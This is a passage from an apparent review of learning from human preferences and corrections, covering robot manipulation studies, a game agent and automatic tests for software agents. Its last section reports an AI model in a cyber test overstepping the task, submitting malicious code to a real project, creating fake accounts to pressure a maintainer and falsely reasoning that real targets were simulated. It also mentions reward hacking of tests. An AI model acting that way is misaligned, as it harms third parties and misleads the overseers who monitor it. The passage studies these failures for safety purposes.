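| Imitation as a guide, with the task reward (SILRI) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
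| As stored experience, with the task reward (HIL-SERL) | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| To adjust estimates of future reward (PVP*) | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| Imitation only (HG-DAgger) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| To estimate value, without the task reward (HACO) | 0% | 6% | 4% |

On the sandbag task, OHP-RL succeeded 68% of the time and the best imitation-based method 66% when a person guided the arm towards the goal. When the person only moved the arm away from danger, the success rate fell to 52% for OHP-RL and 30% for the imitation method. A correction that only avoids danger is a poor example to copy, but it can still show which action was worse.

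These preferences mainly supplemented the task reward. When Mo and colleagues stopped training the policy to pursue that reward, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. The study therefore doesn't show that preferences can replace a task reward, which was the aim in 2017.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses human corrections to identify robot actions that should receive less credit. If a robot makes a mistake, a person corrects it and the task then succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning also gives credit to the actions that led to the mistake. The paper's method, PACT, looks for a stretch before the takeover in which the task seems to move backwards, and reduces the credit for that stretch if the robot's value estimates conflict with the person's choice. For example, if the robot rates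 its own rejected action at 0.8 and the person's at 0.5, PACT subtracts up to 0.3 from the values it assigns to the actions in that stretch, with the largest reduction at the end.

Across five real tasks, PACT averaged an 82.5% success rate, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. On assembly, the hardest task, PACT succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10% for HIL-SERL. A person still had to control the robot for 47% of its steps during about two hours of assembly training, which is roughly an hour of hands-on work, and watch it the rest of the time.

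Neither intervention method started from a large pretrained policy. OHP-RL's only pretrained component was a small image-processing network. Robometer's robots, by contrast, needed people only to reset the scene. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that pretraining reduces how closely people must supervise a robot.

### A pretrained agent in a 3D game

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the usual chatbot training sequence to an agent that plays Bleeding Edge, a team-based console game. A network with 103 million parameters first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. Like a human player, it saw only the screen and controlled the game through 12 buttons and two joysticks.

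At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three pads that launch them into the main arena. The researchers wanted the agent to always choose one particular pad. The crossing takes about ten seconds, and an agent that presses buttons at random never completes it. After imitation training, the agent reached any one of the three pads 56% of the time. Extra training on 300 good examples raised this to 89%, while an agent trained only on those 300 examples reached a pad about 80% of the time.

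A program then compared runs. It ranked those that ended at the chosen pad first, those that ended at another pad second, and those that reached no pad last, breaking ties in favor of faster runs. The reward model used the agent's own pretrained network to process the screen. After training on only about 100 comparisons, it correctly predicted more than 90% of new ones. Reward models that used a random, untrained layer instead did worse at every number of comparisons.

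This is far fewer than the 5,500 labels that Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game, but the question was also easier. Although the screen and controls were complex, anyone who sees the end of a run knows which pad the agent reached.

Training on the learned reward took about a day of game time. It worked well for the left-hand pad, even with a reward model fitted to 100 comparisons, but the success rate for the right-hand pad was only about 40% after a day. The agent started on the right in half of all matches, and Jelley and colleagues found that it almost never reached the right-hand pad from there, so those matches contained almost no good behaviour to reward.

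The 300 good examples had helped to cause this by making the agent's behavior more reliable but less varied. Without them, the agent learned to reach the left and right pads about equally well, though less reliably. Pretraining had made the exploration problem much smaller, but a single gap in the agent's behavior was enough to bring it back. The researchers solved it by first having the agent imitate the 20% of its earlier runs that the reward model scored highest, then training it on the reward itself.

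The method also relied on more than a year's worth of recorded play. Players had produced it for their own enjoyment, so it took up none of the researchers' labelling time. No such recordings exist for a new kind of robot, which is partly why Rahtz and colleagues had to pay people for 160 hours of exploration in their 3D arena.

Larger game worlds would be a harder test. Jelley and colleagues mention an agent that learned from 70,000 hours of video of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build whatever they like. Its developers then trained it further on a reward written in code. Code can count the tools an agent makes, but it can't easily measure whether a house looks good. People could judge that by comparing pictures.

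### Why success in chat is limited evidence

A chatbot's task is unusually well suited to preference training. A person can usually read a whole reply and give a single judgement of it. Jelley and colleagues note that language-model training usually gives one reward at the end of a reply, so the algorithm can reinforce the whole reply without working out which words earned the reward. The trained model also stays close to the one it started from. Jelley and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ahmadian and colleagues that a standard safeguard against large policy changes rarely takes effect in this kind of training.

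A software agent may read files, run commands and edit code for hours. Its early actions affect what it can do later, and a deleted file may not matter until much further into the task. If the result is bad, a preference label doesn't show which command was responsible.

A simple model shows how quickly this problem grows. Suppose a run consists of $N$ decisions, each of which is good or bad with equal probability, and a person always prefers the run with more good decisions. Now take two runs that differ on one particular decision. If all the other decisions are random, the run that got this one right wins the comparison with probability of roughly

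$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.56}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

It wins about 68% of the time with 10 decisions but about 52% with 1,000, because the other 999 decisions almost always settle the result. The number of comparisons needed to detect this advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, and so roughly in proportion to $N$. Learning that one decision matters therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons in the longer task, and each comparison takes longer to make.

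Real training can do better than this, because the same kind of decision may occur many times in a run and a pretrained reward model may detect an obvious mistake without labels. Developers can also ask about parts of a run. Robometer scores every frame, and Torne and colleagues' use of separate criteria tied rewards more closely to particular events. In one table-setting example, the reward learned from overall preferences jumped near the end, when the robot had completed nothing important, while the rewards learned from separate criteria rose when it put down each plate, the cup and the cutlery.

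Mo and colleagues tested their method on tasks no longer than pushing a ball or moving a bag, and they named longer tasks as a limitation. A chatbot's success on short replies is weak evidence that human preference labels will also work for training an agent to do a day of programming.

### Automatic checks in place of preferences

For many software tasks, developers can run the program and test the result instead of collecting preference labels. A test can easily be repeated thousands of times, and a confident explanation doesn't change its result. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance found that scores can also keep improving for longer with such checks than with learned preferences.

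A test is still a proxy reward and open to reward hacking, as the cheating on programming tests in Leike's essay shows. A program may also pass every test the developer thought to write, yet contain a hidden security flaw or be something nobody else can maintain.

*CoRe* gives a physical example of the same problem. A language model proposes several reward formulas for hammering in a nail. If a program chooses the formula whose agent drives in the most nails, it may choose one that heavily rewards the nail's position but gives little reward for how the robot uses the hammer. The robot can then hit the nail with the handle. *CoRe* instead chooses the formula that agrees most often with preference labels on videos of the robot. This is also faster, because it doesn't require training an agent to test each formula.

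A vision-language model supplied those labels, so the method replaces one automatic evaluation with another. Unlike a completion test, which checks only whether the nail is in, a comparison of videos can also take into account how it got there.

For software agents, this suggests using tests for requirements that a program can check and preferences for the rest, such as whether the code is clear or the agent stayed within its instructions. OHP-RL similarly used a classifier to recognise success and a person to correct how the arm moved. But the judgements left for preference labels are harder, because once tests cover correctness, the remaining questions are often ones that experts disagree on or can answer only by reading the agent's full record.

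### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

A pretrained model may also predict that people would object to an action and still take it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

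UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often carried out the attack in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially marked in Mythos 5.

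Investigators have not traced this behaviour to preference training. Models like Mythos 5 go through several kinds of training, and the incident doesn't show which, if any, caused the behaviour.

It does show why judging a model's answers is a poor substitute for judging its actions. The model could give the right answer about harm, as optimists would expect, so a person comparing its answers might have found nothing to correct. To give the attack a low rating, the person would have had to watch the model carry out a task, notice the attack among its other actions, and recognise that the target was real.

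The model's written reasoning could mislead that person too, because it presented the targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.
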